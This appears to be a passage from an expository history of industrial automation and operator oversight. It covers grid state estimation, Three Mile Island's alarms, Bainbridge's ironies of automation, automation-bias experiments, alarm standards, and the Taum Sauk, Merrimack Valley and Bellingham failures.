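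To find the bad reading, the estimator next divides each residual by its expected size, because a single meter can pull the estimate towards its own reading and so hide part of its error. Line A–C still has by far the largest result. The program removes that reading and repeats the calculation. The other four readings now fit exactly, and the estimate for line A–C becomes 150 MW, the true flow, so the operator sees a correct value even though the line's meter is broken.

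This works only with enough spare readings. If the three line meters were the only ones, the same fault would produce residuals of +20, +20 and −20, so the program could detect a problem but not identify the faulty meter.

### When the record of the network is wrong

*Bad Data Analysis for Power System State Estimation* (Handschin, Schweppe and colleagues, 1975) divided state estimation into four operations: "hypothesize structure; estimate; detect; identify". The first means assuming which equipment is connected to what, and the other three depend on that assumption. Substations report the position of many switches automatically, but staff may have to enter others by hand, and either method can produce a wrong record.

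Suppose line A–C is out of service but the computer's record shows it as connected. All the power for C now travels through B. This time every meter is right:

| Meter | Reading (MW) | Estimate (MW) | Residual (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, A to B | 250 | 100 | +150 |
| Flow, B to C | 200 | 50 | +150 |
| Flow, A to C | 0 | 150 | −150 |
| Generation at A | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| Demand at C | 200 | 200 | 0 |

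The program detects a serious error, but its correction makes the result worse. After scaling, the residuals on lines A–B and B–C tie for the largest. If the program discards the A–B meter and recalculates, the generation meter at A has the largest scaled residual, so the program discards that too. The three remaining readings then fit the false model perfectly, and the result shows substation A consuming 200 MW when it is actually generating 250 MW.

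Anybody would notice such an absurd answer in a network of three substations. A wrong model is more dangerous when there are no meters on the lines, only on the generation at A and the demand at B and C. Those readings fit the wrong model exactly, so every residual is zero and the display shows 100 MW on a line that is carrying 250 MW.

Schweppe and Wildes had already treated detecting modelling errors as part of the problem, and engineers later developed better tests for them. D'Antona's *Power System Static-State Estimation With Uncertain Network Parameters as Input Data*, for example, allows for uncertainty in the lines' electrical characteristics as well as in the meters. Still, no calculation can correct a wrong record if the available readings fit it as well as the correct one. A wrong line status disabled an important estimator in the American Midwest on the day of the August 2003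 blackout.

### Testing the next failure

In the 1970s control centres began using estimates of the grid's current state to work out what would happen if something failed next, a test called *contingency analysis*. The test helps operators follow the N-1 criterion, which the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force describes as operating the system so that it stays reliable even after the loss of a key generator or line.

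The program takes the estimated state, removes one element from the model, recalculates all the flows and voltages, and checks them against their limits. It then puts the element back and removes the next one on its list. Suppose each line in the triangle can carry 200 MW. With all three in service, the flows of 100, 50 and 150 MW are acceptable. But if line A–C failed, line A–B would have to carry the full 250 MW. The operator has to act before anything goes wrong, for instance by starting a 50 MW generator at C. A would then produce only 200 MW, and the grid could survive the loss of any one line. The utility may have to pay more for electricity from C to protect against a failure that probably won't happen that day.

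Any mistake in the estimate carries over into the test. If line A–C is already out but the record shows it in service, the program warns that line A–B would carry 250 MW if A–C failed. The operator plans for a possible overload, although A–B is already overloaded.

The limits entered in the computer matter just as much. Suppose each of the five lines from Beck carried 356 MW in 1965. After the loss of one, the other four would have carried 445 MW each. The relays would trip at 375 MW, but a program that compared the load only with what the wires could safely carry might well have reported no problem unless somebody had entered the relay settings too. The usual form of the test also calculates only the steady flows after a failure, so it would have missed the unstable swings that broke up New York State's main lines within a second.

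In practice, operators could test for only a limited number of failures. A grid with 1,000 elements requires 1,000 calculations for single losses but 499,500 for every possible pair. Operators therefore relied on having time to restore a safety margin after the first loss. On 13 July 1977 in New York, lightning disconnected two major lines on a shared tower at once, and the resulting switching also isolated a large nuclear unit. A second strike hit two more lines 18.5 minutes later. A bent relay contact, a tree and a broken transformer control then contributed to the loss of more connections. Consolidated Edison's dispatchers had about an hour, compared with 12 minutes in 1965, and took several steps to save the system, but it collapsed. Nine million people lost power, some for up to 26 hours.

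The test also has to be repeated whenever the grid changes. In August 1996 two lightly loaded lines in the north-western United States touched trees and tripped. Nobody had run new studies, so for the next hour operators did not know that the system had become unsafe, and a much larger blackout followed.

### What operators could see and check

By the 1980s an operator in a well-equipped control centre could see the condition of a whole network on screens, including lines without working meters. The computer adjusted generation, detected many bad readings and warned of overloads before they happened. People could not have done those calculations by hand quickly enough for the results to be useful.

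Automation had not made operators fast enough to stop a cascade. Myrda and Grijalva (2017), in *The Need for Next Generation Grid Energy Management System*, found that the basic method of collecting measurements had not changed since the 1960s. With one reading every two seconds, all five lines from Beck would be lost within two or three screen updates.

The new displays were also harder to verify. An operator reading a dial in 1965 could telephone the substation and ask somebody to read the same instrument. When a computer calculated the flow on an unmetered line, there was no instrument to check, and checking the figure by hand meant repeating a calculation that used hundreds or thousands of readings. *Electrical blackouts* cites the task force's finding that most control facilities did not have direct readings for all the equipment they needed to see, and that use of estimators was uneven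 across 140 American control centres. Operators could still notice a figure that looked wrong for the time of day, provided they stayed in practice.

In December 1982 high winds brought down a transmission tower on the West Coast, and the failures that followed cut off power to more than five million people. Investigators found that the amount and arrangement of data on the control-room displays made it hard for operators to tell how far the disturbance had spread or what to do about it.

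## Operators become monitors, 1979 to 2000

Hard-to-read displays had already contributed to the worst accident at an American nuclear power station. On 28 March 1979 the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, lost much of its cooling water while its operators worried that it had too much. Much of the safety equipment acted automatically, though no computer was running the plant. The operators' job was to watch lights, dials and alarms and to step in when something went wrong. Automation was giving operators in other control rooms the same job.

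### The valve light

Shortly after 4 a.m. the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose. As designed, a relief valve opened to release it, and the reactor shut itself down within seconds. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open and cooling water kept escaping.

The control room had an indicator light for this valve. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Operators have good reason to trust such a light, because valves usually close when signaled, but it misleads them when the valve fails. A position sensor on the valve could have shown whether it had closed.

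Other instruments did give clues. Under one emergency procedure, a temperature of 200°F in the drain pipe behind the valve was a sign that the valve was open, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F. But a small leak had kept that pipe hot for some time, and the crew assumed the extra heat was left over from the valve's brief, normal opening. At 4:11 an alarm signalled water in the sump of the reactor building, another sign of a leak. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), some of the other instruments gave inadequate or misleading information.

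The most misleading instrument was a water-level gauge on a tank connected to the reactor. Steam forming in the reactor was pushing water up into the tank, so the level rose while the system as a whole was losing water. Emergency pumps had started automatically and were adding about 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators had been trained never to let the system fill completely, because its pressure would then be hard to control. They trusted the gauge and, having full authority to overrule the automatic system, cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. The commission concluded that if they had left the pumps alone, the reactor core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

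The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, until the crew closed a second valve behind it. Witnesses gave different accounts of why the crew did this. A telephone question from the manufacturer's representative may have prompted it, or a suggestion from a supervisor arriving for the next shift. One operator testified that the crew could think of nothing else to try. In the first two accounts, the prompt came from someone who had not spent two hours working from the wrong explanation.

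The manufacturer and the NRC had already seen this failure. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators also interfered with the emergency pumps. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the crew closed the second valve after about 20 minutes. Both organisations investigated, but neither told other utilities what operators should do. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote in a memo that the same event at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the core.

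### More alarms than anyone could read

More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. Craig Faust, one of the operators, told the commission, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and several instruments ran off the end of their scales.

At Three Mile Island, a computer printed a record of each alarm, but the printer ran more than an hour behind, so operators could not have used it to see what had just happened. It also jammed at one point, which lost information. Hanover College's *Three Mile Island*, a set of lecture notes, says that the printer produced one item every four seconds, or 15 a minute, and that the first 100 alarms arrived within two minutes. Printing those alone would have taken nearly seven minutes, and a delay of an hour means that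 about 900 messages were waiting.

The alarm panel was also crowded on normal days. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit. Operators testified that a maintenance tag hung over one of the lights for the emergency water valves. When dozens of alarms are always lit, operators get used to them and can easily miss a new one.

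Burns and Roe, which designed the plant, recognised the danger of too many alarms at the design stage but never resolved it. After an incident in April 1978, a year before the accident, a control-room operator complained to his superiors about problems with the room. He did not have the authority to change the panel himself, and the utility took no corrective action.

### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, turned such problems into a general argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper is mainly about process industries, such as chemical plants, and takes some of its examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argued that designers who automate operators' work because they consider operators unreliable also make errors themselves, and can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. The operator is left with the rest, which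 may be an arbitrary collection of difficult jobs.

Operators' remaining work is mostly watching the automation and taking over when it can't handle a situation. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

Taking over control requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level quickly and smoothly, with few adjustments. An inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around the target. Bainbridge reasoned that an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become inexperienced again. Operators also usually take over when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal work.

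Operators' knowledge fades too. They need to know how the plant behaves in general, which people learn by controlling it and seeing the results, and what it is doing at the moment. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn the plant's current state. Someone who has only been monitoring has to work this out during the emergency. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first automated plants worked well because the people monitoring them had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never acquire those skills.

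She cited studies showing that even highly motivated people can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm is therefore needed, but someone must still notice if the alarm system fails. Requiring operators to write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without thinking about them. Operators also can't check the computer's decisions as it makes them if the utility bought it because it can process more factors, and do so faster, than a person can.

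She added that a good controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a controller keeps a water main at 5 bar and the pipe begins to leak. The controller speeds up the pump, and the display still shows 5 bar. As the leak grows, the pump runs faster until it reaches full speed and can no longer hold the pressure. An operator who watches only the pressure sees hours of normal readings followed by an emergency. Someone adjusting the pump by hand would have noticed having to keep turning it up.

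Bainbridge still wanted machines to shut a process down automatically where doing so was simple and cheap. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If that was impossible and the consequences were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process. Elsewhere she suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short part of each shift, or else practise on simulators. She also wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Managers who automate to save on staff are unlikely to welcome one implication of her argument, that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training because their operators get the least practice.

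The paper left open how large these effects are and whether the benefits of automation outweigh them. An automated plant that has one badly handled emergency in ten years may still be safer than one that people run by hand with mistakes every month. Later experiments tested parts of the argument, mostly with people flying simulated aircraft.

### Do people stop watching?

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested the claim about watching. Forty people took part in four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic monitor checked for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice any it missed. The monitor's reliability stayed either high or low for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

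After about 20 minutes, people whose automated monitor had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose monitor's reliability kept changing. Some of the constant monitors were consistently poor, so good performance can't fully explain the difference. People seem to have stopped checking because the monitor's reliability was steady.

The experiment also narrowed Bainbridge's claim. When people had nothing to do except monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. At least over half an hour, people neglected monitoring because other work competed for their attention. A grid operator who also answers the telephone and writes switching orders is in a similar position. Making the automation less predictable would be a poor remedy, though. Bainbridge had already warned that operators would stop trusting a computer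 if designers made it fail more often to keep them alert.

### Taking back control

Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts, and then made it fail to see how people performed without it. People who understood the situation less well took longer to make decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought participants most likely lost understanding because they had shifted from working out the situation themselves to passively receiving the computer's answer. The amount of control people kept while the system was working greatly affected how much understanding they lost.

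That supports Bainbridge's point about building up a picture during the emergency, but a laboratory session is too short to test her claim that skill fades over years. She cited studies comparing experienced and inexperienced operators, which show that practice matters but didn't follow anyone who stopped practising. Her claim about fading skill is therefore the less well supported part of her argument.

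*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined data from 18 experiments on how much to automate, because individual experiments had given inconsistent results. According to Johnson's (2025) summary, with more automation, people and machines together did better in routine operation and people had less work, but they understood the situation less well and recovered less well when the automation failed. Onnasch and colleagues found that the harm was most likely when automation went beyond analysing information and chose the action.

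### When the computer's advice is wrong

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking. It can lead to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not report it, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong instruction from the machine even though other information contradicts it.

Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report to the US space agency NASA. Eighty students tracked a target with a joystick for a little over an hour while watching four gauges and a map for 100 events that needed a response. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do, but it missed six events and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

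The table gives the average number of correct responses. The report doesn't list a separate score for the unaided group on the six wrong instructions, but its totals imply full marks, because that group had no instructions to follow.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced the event correctly | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
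| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| All events | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for those who had only the gauges and map. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

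Even so, the students with the aid did better overall. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about six fewer on the last twelve. But if an error on the last twelve did twice as much damage as an ordinary miss, the aid would have done more harm than good. The two kinds of error may do similar damage in a billing office, but in a control room an event that the computer misses could black out a city.

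Skitka, Mosier and Burdick apparently describe the same experiment in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They emphasise in the abstract that people without the aid outperformed those who had it. In the NASA figures, this is true of the events that the aid missed or got wrong, but not of the whole task.

Skitka tested whether adding a second person would reduce errors, using 144 students who worked alone or in pairs and received different training. The pairs made about as many errors as the students who worked alone. Telling students that they must verify every instruction did not produce a significant improvement, and neither did showing the word "Verify" beside each one. Teaching students about automation bias and its two kinds of error partly helped. They followed an average of 2.6 wrong instructions out of six, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but still missed as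 many events when the aid was silent. A utility that requires one or two operators to approve each of a computer's recommendations can't assume that anyone has checked them.

Bainbridge also described an experiment in which computer advice made operators perform worse, because they still made every decision themselves and then had the extra work of comparing each one with the computer's.

### Students and trained operators

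The experiment could exaggerate or understate the problem in control rooms. The students flew only a simulation, with no licence to lose and nobody at risk, which could have made them more careless than operators. But their computer failed twelve times in about an hour, while a control-room alarm system may work for years without an obvious failure, which gives operators more reason to stop checking.

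Studies of professionals suggest that the tendency is real. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, found complacency and automation bias in novices and experts, and in individuals and teams. It concluded that practice does not cure complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's training result, however, shows that some training can reduce one part of automation bias.

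Newer decision aids have produced the same effect. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues reported that wrong suggestions from a decision-support system made radiologists of all experience levels less accurate at reading mammograms. The less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the advice. But Kathleen Mosier, who worked with Skitka, found that more experienced pilots were more likely to miss an event that the automation had not announced. Experience may help people recognise bad advice but also give them more reason to rely on equipment that has worked well for them.

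It is harder to say how often operators will make such errors. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt experimental data as well as models of automation, because they believe complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. A nuclear plant certainly differs from an experiment with four gauges and a joystick. A utility should not use the 41% figure in its risk calculations, but the figure is a good reason to test its own operators on a simulator whose alarms sometimes fail to sound.

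Case studies suggest that the wider argument has lasted too. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) looked at three fields that depend heavily on technology and found that Bainbridge's ironies persisted.

### Limiting the number of alarms

Engineers could reduce the number of alarms that operators had to deal with, even though they could not make operators more attentive. When each alarm needed its own lamp and wiring, adding one cost money and took up space on the panel. On a computer, adding one took a few minutes of typing, so the number of alarms grew. EEMUA 191, a guide that the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association first published in 1999, and ISA-18.2, a standard that the International Society of Automation issued in 2009, set out how to control that growth.

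Both begin by defining an alarm. Under ISA-18.2, an alarm must signal an abnormal condition that requires a timely response from the operator. For each entry on the list, staff ask what the operator should do, how soon, and what will happen otherwise. If the operator has nothing to do, the message belongs in a log. If a response is needed, its urgency and the consequences of not responding determine the alarm's priority.

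The next step is to remove repeated alarms. Suppose an alarm sounds when a tank falls below 5.0 metres, and ripples keep moving the measured level between 4.99 and 5.01. The alarm may go off dozens of times an hour. If the program clears the alarm only when the level gets back to 5.1 metres, it sounds once. Engineers can also suppress alarms that predictably follow from another fault. When a pump stops, for example, the program can show only the pump alarm and not the low-flow and low-pressure alarms further down the pipe.

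Both documents also set target rates. During normal operation, an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes is acceptable, and ISA-18.2 gives about two as the most an operator can manage. More than ten in ten minutes counts as an alarm flood. The first minutes at Three Mile Island produced ten times that many alarms.

However, a control room can have a low average alarm rate and still have floods of alarms. One alarm every ten minutes comes to 1,008 a week, and a burst of 100 during one emergency raises the total by only 10%. ISA-18.2 therefore also recommends that a system spend less than about 1% of its time in flood. But 1% of a week is an hour and 40 minutes, which is most of the time the valve at Three Mile Island was open. A control room could meet the target even if alarms overwhelmed its operators in the one emergency of the year. Engineers therefore also need to test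 how the alarm panel behaves when a major piece of equipment fails.

Somebody also has to be willing to remove alarms. An engineer who adds an unnecessary alarm is unlikely to be blamed for it, but a manager who removes one may have to explain that decision after an accident. The list will probably grow again unless the utility makes a particular person responsible for all of it.

Counting alarms also can't reveal that an alarm system has stopped working, since it then produces no alarms and meets every target. For events that are rare but urgent, Bainbridge suggested installing "alarms on alarms" if necessary.

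## Automatic control on false readings: pipelines, a reservoir and a gas network, 1999 to 2018

An automatic controller acts on instrument readings, which may be wrong. Suppose a controller has to fill a tank to 5 metres, but the level sensor reads one metre too low. The controller won't stop the pump until the water is 6 metres deep. If the walls are only 5.5 metres high, the tank overflows, even though the program has followed its instructions.

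If a sensor's error is e (the reading minus the true value), a controller that holds the reading at a set point s holds the true value at s − e. In the tank, the set point is 5 and the error is −1, so the true level is 5 − (−1) = 6. A more precise controller would only hold the tank at the wrong level more precisely. Either a person has to notice that the reading is wrong, or a separate device has to stop the pump.

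The error can also grow without limit if the sensor is measuring a different tank, because its reading never responds to the pump and the controller keeps pumping until something else stops it. A reservoir in Missouri failed in 2005 because its sensors read too low, and a gas network in Massachusetts failed in 2018 because its regulators were sensing the wrong pipe.

### Taum Sauk, 2005

Taum Sauk was a pumped-storage plant. Its owner, AmerenUE, usually pumped water up to a mountaintop reservoir at night and let it run back down through turbines during the day. A rockfill dam more than a mile long surrounded the reservoir, with a 10-foot concrete wall on top. The reservoir had no spillway to carry away excess water, so AmerenUE relied on instruments to stop the pumps before it overflowed. Operators at another power station ran the plant remotely, and nobody was on site during the nightly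 filling, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Report shows Ameren Corp. moved alarm gauges before dam collapse*.

In autumn 2004 AmerenUE lined the reservoir to reduce leaks and replaced the level instruments. Three pressure sensors hung inside a plastic pipe at an elevation of 1,500 feet. Each measured the pressure of the water above it, and the program converted that pressure to a depth and added 1,500 to get the water level. Bolts would have pierced the new liner, so the installers tied the pipe to two steel cables anchored only at the top and bottom of the slope.

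The fastenings failed, and the flow from the pumps probably pushed the pipe sideways. Because the sensors' wires were fixed at the top of the wall, the bend in the pipe pulled the sensors upwards. The *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006), by staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licensed the plant, estimates that they ended up about 4 feet too high. With the water surface at 1,597.7 feet, a sensor at 1,500 feet has 97.7 feet of water above it, but a sensor at 1,504 feet has only 93.7. The program still assumes the sensor is at 1,500 feet, so it reports a level of 1,593.7 feet. It averaged the sensors' readings to get a more reliable figure, but this couldn't remove the error because all the sensors hung in the same pipe.

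AmerenUE's staff had several warnings. On 25 September 2005, in strong winds from the remnants of Hurricane Rita, workers saw water pouring over the wall and compared it to Niagara Falls. Two days later, staff climbed onto a vehicle to look over the wall and found calm water within four inches of the top. They removed one sensor that disagreed with the others and added 0.4 feet to the average of the remaining two.

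In early October they discovered that the pipe had bowed. They lowered the last pump's shutoff level from 1,596 feet to 1,594. One of them explained in an e-mail that this was "so that we won't pump over the reservoir walls" (quoted in Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006, *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*). The lowest part of the wall was at 1,597 feet, so the new setting allowed for a sensor error of up to 3 feet. This margin would have been enough if the pipe had stayed where it was, but it was still loose.

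AmerenUE finished designing a stronger mounting on 25 October and planned to install it the following spring. Until then, staff compared the reading with the actual water level only once a week. FERC learned of the September overflow and the bowed pipe only after the dam had failed.

### The backup at Taum Sauk

The plant also had two backup probes near the top of the wall, designed to stop the pumps when water touched them. In November 2004 they were at 1,596.0 and 1,596.2 feet, and either could stop the pumps. After the probes caused some false stops, which staff blamed on waves, an engineering contractor changed the program so that a probe had to stay wet for 60 seconds before the pumps stopped. In February 2005 he changed it again so that both probes had to be wet. He later suggested that he had done this to match a similar change to the probes that guarded against low water.

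Somebody also raised the probes, but investigators could not establish who or when. After the failure, they found the lower probe at about 1,597.4 feet and the upper at about 1,597.7, both higher than the lowest part of the wall. The dam had settled unevenly, leaving the wall beside the probes about a foot higher than its lowest point. An employee who measured from the top of the wall there would have found both probes several inches below it and might have thought they were at a safe height.

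| Taum Sauk, 14 December 2005 | Elevation (feet) |
|---|---|
| Displayed water level when the last pump stopped | 1,593.7 |
| Automatic stop for the last pump | 1,594.0 |
| Lowest part of the wall | 1,597.0 |
| Lower backup probe | 1,597.4 |
| Upper backup probe | 1,597.7 |
| Estimated actual water level | 1,597.7 |

Two more clues appeared on the display in the last day. At 5:50 a.m. on 13 December, with the pumps off, a pressure sensor at the power station showed a level 4.2 feet higher than the reservoir sensors did. The station's sensor was less accurate and could not give a usable level while the pumps ran, but its readings had closely matched those of the reservoir sensors the previous winter. If anyone had compared the readings that morning, AmerenUE would have had nearly a day to act.

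That night, with both pumps running, the displayed level did not change for about 12 minutes, when it should have risen by about 2 feet. Hendron and colleagues concluded that the sensors were probably rising as fast as the water. The program recorded how quickly the level changed, but it had no alarm for an implausible rate. A simple check could have warned the operator when both pumps were running and the level wasn't rising.

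At 4:39 a.m. on 14 December the first pump stopped automatically. At 5:15 an operator stopped the second by hand, just before it would have stopped by itself. The operators' screens showed what looked like a normal filling, but water had probably been running over the wall for about eight minutes. The water washed away the rockfill behind the wall, and the reservoir emptied within about 25 minutes. The flood destroyed the home of a state park superintendent and caught motorists on a nearby highway.

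The investigators explained the backup's failure differently. FERC's team thought that the water had reached the lower probe, and that the pumps would have stopped earlier if one wet probe had been enough and the delay had been 10 seconds. Hendron and colleagues put more weight on the height of the probes, which were too high to prevent an overflow whatever the logic. By the time water touched the lower probe, it would have been running nearly five inches deep over the lowest part of the wall. But the dam gave way at a different section, where the wall was about as high as the lower probe. Without the programming change, the pumps might have stopped before much water went over that section, and the dam might not have collapsed.

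The investigators also found a typing error in the program from September 2005 that had disconnected one of the two pumps from the backup altogether. The error made no difference on the night because that pump had already stopped. AmerenUE had no formal procedure for reviewing or testing changes to the program, so whoever made a change decided how much to test it.

A sturdier dam would have been a safeguard that didn't depend on any sensor. Cabin Creek, a Colorado reservoir from the same period, also had no spillway, and its operators also overfilled it. It survived, probably because its builders had compacted the rock and made the outer slope gentler.

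Missouri's Public Service Commission called the collapse avoidable and blamed AmerenUE's management, according to the Southeast Missourian's *PSC Taum Sauk collapse was Ameren management failure*. The commission recommended that the company put one official in charge of safety at all its power plants. Employees had told the Associated Press that the company filled the reservoir as high as possible because every foot of water meant more electricity to sell. That helps explain why the company left so little margin for a wrong reading.

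### Merrimack Valley, 2018

In the Merrimack Valley accident, mechanical regulators did the wrong thing without any software involved. A gas regulator is a valve that lowers the pressure of gas on its way to customers. In a common design, a small tube called a sensing line carries pressure from the pipe beyond the valve to one side of a flexible diaphragm, and a spring pushes against the other side. The spring opens the valve wider when the pressure falls, and the diaphragm closes it again when the pressure rises.

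In the Merrimack Valley, the gas regulators were sensing the pressure in a disconnected main. As that pressure fell, they opened to raise it, but the gas went into the pipes that still served customers, where the regulators could not detect the rising pressure. Household appliances designed for low pressure can leak or produce oversized flames when the pressure is too high.

The mechanical regulators worked as designed. Neither replacing them with a computer nor adding a second regulator would have helped if the new device had sensed pressure on the same disconnected main. The people who plan the pipe work are best placed to prevent such an accident, because they can check where every sensing line goes before anyone disconnects a main. Once the valves have opened, someone has to recognise the overpressure and shut off the gas by another means, and may have very little time to do it.

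### How much protection a backup adds

A backup is most useful if it has its own sensor, logic and way of stopping the process. Engineers estimate its value with methods from two international standards. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants such as refineries. An important figure in both is the probability that a safety device will fail when needed.

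The failures that matter most are dangerous and hidden, such as a high-level switch that has stopped working but gives no sign of it until the water rises. Suppose a device has 2 such failures per million hours, and staff test it once a year and repair any fault they find. The chance that the device has failed is close to zero just after a test and rises to about 0.0175 (0.000002 × 8,760 hours) just before the next one. The average over the year is half of that, about 0.0088, so the device would fail to respond in about 1 of every 114 emergencies.

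If there are two such devices, either of which can stop the process, and their failures are fully independent, the chance that both have failed is the square of the chance for one. The average over the year is 0.0175² ÷ 3, or about 0.0001. The divisor is 3 because the square rises slowly at first and quickly towards the end of the year. The second device appears to make the system more than 80 times safer.

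But two devices of the same make, in the same pipe, maintained by the same person, will share some failures. If 10% of failures disable both, the shared failures contribute 0.1 × 0.0088, or about 0.0009. Adding the independent failures gives about 0.001, ten times the figure for independent devices. A third identical device would barely reduce the risk, because nearly all of it comes from shared failures. A different kind of sensor in a different place would reduce it more.

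The logic that connects the devices matters too. If both have to respond before the process stops, either one can disable the backup by failing:

| Arrangement, tested once a year | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| One device | 0.0088 |
| Two independent devices, either can act | 0.0001 |
| Two devices, either can act, 10% of failures shared | 0.001 |
| Two independent devices, both must act | 0.017 |

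At Taum Sauk, the contractor changed the backup from an "either" arrangement, in which one probe could trigger a stop, to a "both" arrangement, in which two were needed. If the probes had been as reliable as the devices in this example, the pair would have been about twice as likely to fail as a single probe. False stops were a real problem because they interrupt the plant and lead staff to distrust the backup. A common solution is to install three sensors and stop the process when any two signal danger. With 10% of failures shared, this arrangement also has a failure probability of about 0.001, and one faulty sensor can't stop the plant by itself.

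These figures cover devices that break at random, not a working probe in the wrong place. Investigators tested the probes after the collapse and found that both worked, so a calculation based on broken devices would have given AmerenUE false confidence. The backup also shared two control computers with the ordinary level controls, and the same people could change both. A realistic test would have been to raise the water slowly, with someone watching at the lowest part of the wall, and see whether the pumps stopped.

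Testing more often can help more than adding equipment. A single device from the example, tested every month, has a failure probability of about 0.0007, which is lower than that of two devices with shared failures tested once a year. But frequent testing helps only if the test finds the fault. If the test always misses it, the fault can stay hidden for the life of the equipment, and over 20 years the average chance of failure rises to about 0.16.

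### Bellingham, 1999

The Olympic Pipe Line Company had a safety valve with a fault that its test could not detect. Olympic carried petrol and other fuels from refineries in Washington State through about 400 miles of pipe. In December 1998 it opened the Bayview terminal, which could not withstand the full pressure of the pipeline feeding it. *Safety Recommendation*, a 2002 letter from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes three layers of protection. A control valve reduced the flow to keep the pressure at about 600 pounds per square inch (psi). If that wasn't enough, a relief valve was supposed to divert fuel into a tank. At 700 psi, a block valve would shut off the pipeline where it entered the terminal.

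The manufacturer had misread the order and set the relief valve to open at 100 psi. When staff first filled the terminal's pipes, the valve opened too soon. They replaced a spring with one that turned out to be identical and raised the setting, which made the valve unreliable. A mechanic then tested the pilot, a small valve that triggers the main one, by applying pressure with a hand-held rig. The pilot moved, so he concluded that the valve worked, but the test did not show whether the main valve would open. When investigators later tested the whole valve, it stayed shut at almost 800 psi.

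The block valve therefore had to do the relief valve's job as well. It closed 41 times in six months, and each closure sent a pressure surge back up the pipeline. Olympic's managers didn't treat the closures as abnormal, because the valve was closing at the pressure they had set. The controllers told management about their difficulties but received no further guidance, and learned by trial and error how to limit the surges.

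A contractor's digging machinery had gouged the pipe about 23 miles upstream, in the city of Bellingham, in 1993 or 1994. Inspection tools sent through the pipe in 1996 and 1997 detected something unusual there. Olympic planned to dig up the pipe but found the ground too wet, and later decided the defects didn't need further investigation.

### The controls stop responding

On the afternoon of 10 June 1999, a pipeline controller who was temporarily working as the computer administrator added two records to a database on Olympic's SCADA system. He had no formal training in the system and was working on the computer running the pipeline. At about 3:10 p.m. the computer began to report errors. He checked the new records, found nothing wrong and left the room for about 15 minutes without telling the controllers.

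NTSB's *Pipeline Rupture and Subsequent Fire in Bellingham, Washington, June 10, 1999* (2002) reconstructed what followed from the computer's log:

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:17 | The controller switches the delivery to another customer, and the pressure starts to rise as usual |
| 3:18 | He orders a second pump to start at an unstaffed station to relieve the pressure, but the system doesn't carry out the command |
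| 3:23 | An electrician at another station shuts down a pump by hand after the controller telephones him |
| 3:27–3:28 | The block valve at Bayview closes, and the pressure just upstream rises from 215 to 1,494 psi |
| 3:28 | The pipe bursts in Bellingham |
| 3:29 | The pressure upstream of the valve falls to 230 psi |

The controller knew what to do and had the authority to do it, but his commands no longer reached the pump. The NTSB concluded that he could probably have prevented the surge if the computers had kept working, and that an undamaged pipe would probably have survived it. The pipe burst at about 1,433 psi, just under the permitted maximum of 1,440, and had passed a test at 1,820 psi when new.

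Olympic had a backup SCADA computer. To keep the two computers identical, the system automatically copied every database change to the backup, including the new records. The administrator brought the backup online at about 3:28, but it never worked properly. An identical backup protects against a broken circuit board, but a bad record that disables the main computer can also disable the backup once it is copied there.

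The system became stable at about 3:48, after a supervisor deleted the records. Investigators could not reproduce the fault, so the NTSB said only that the database work had "likely" caused it. It recommended that pipeline companies test such changes on a separate computer first.

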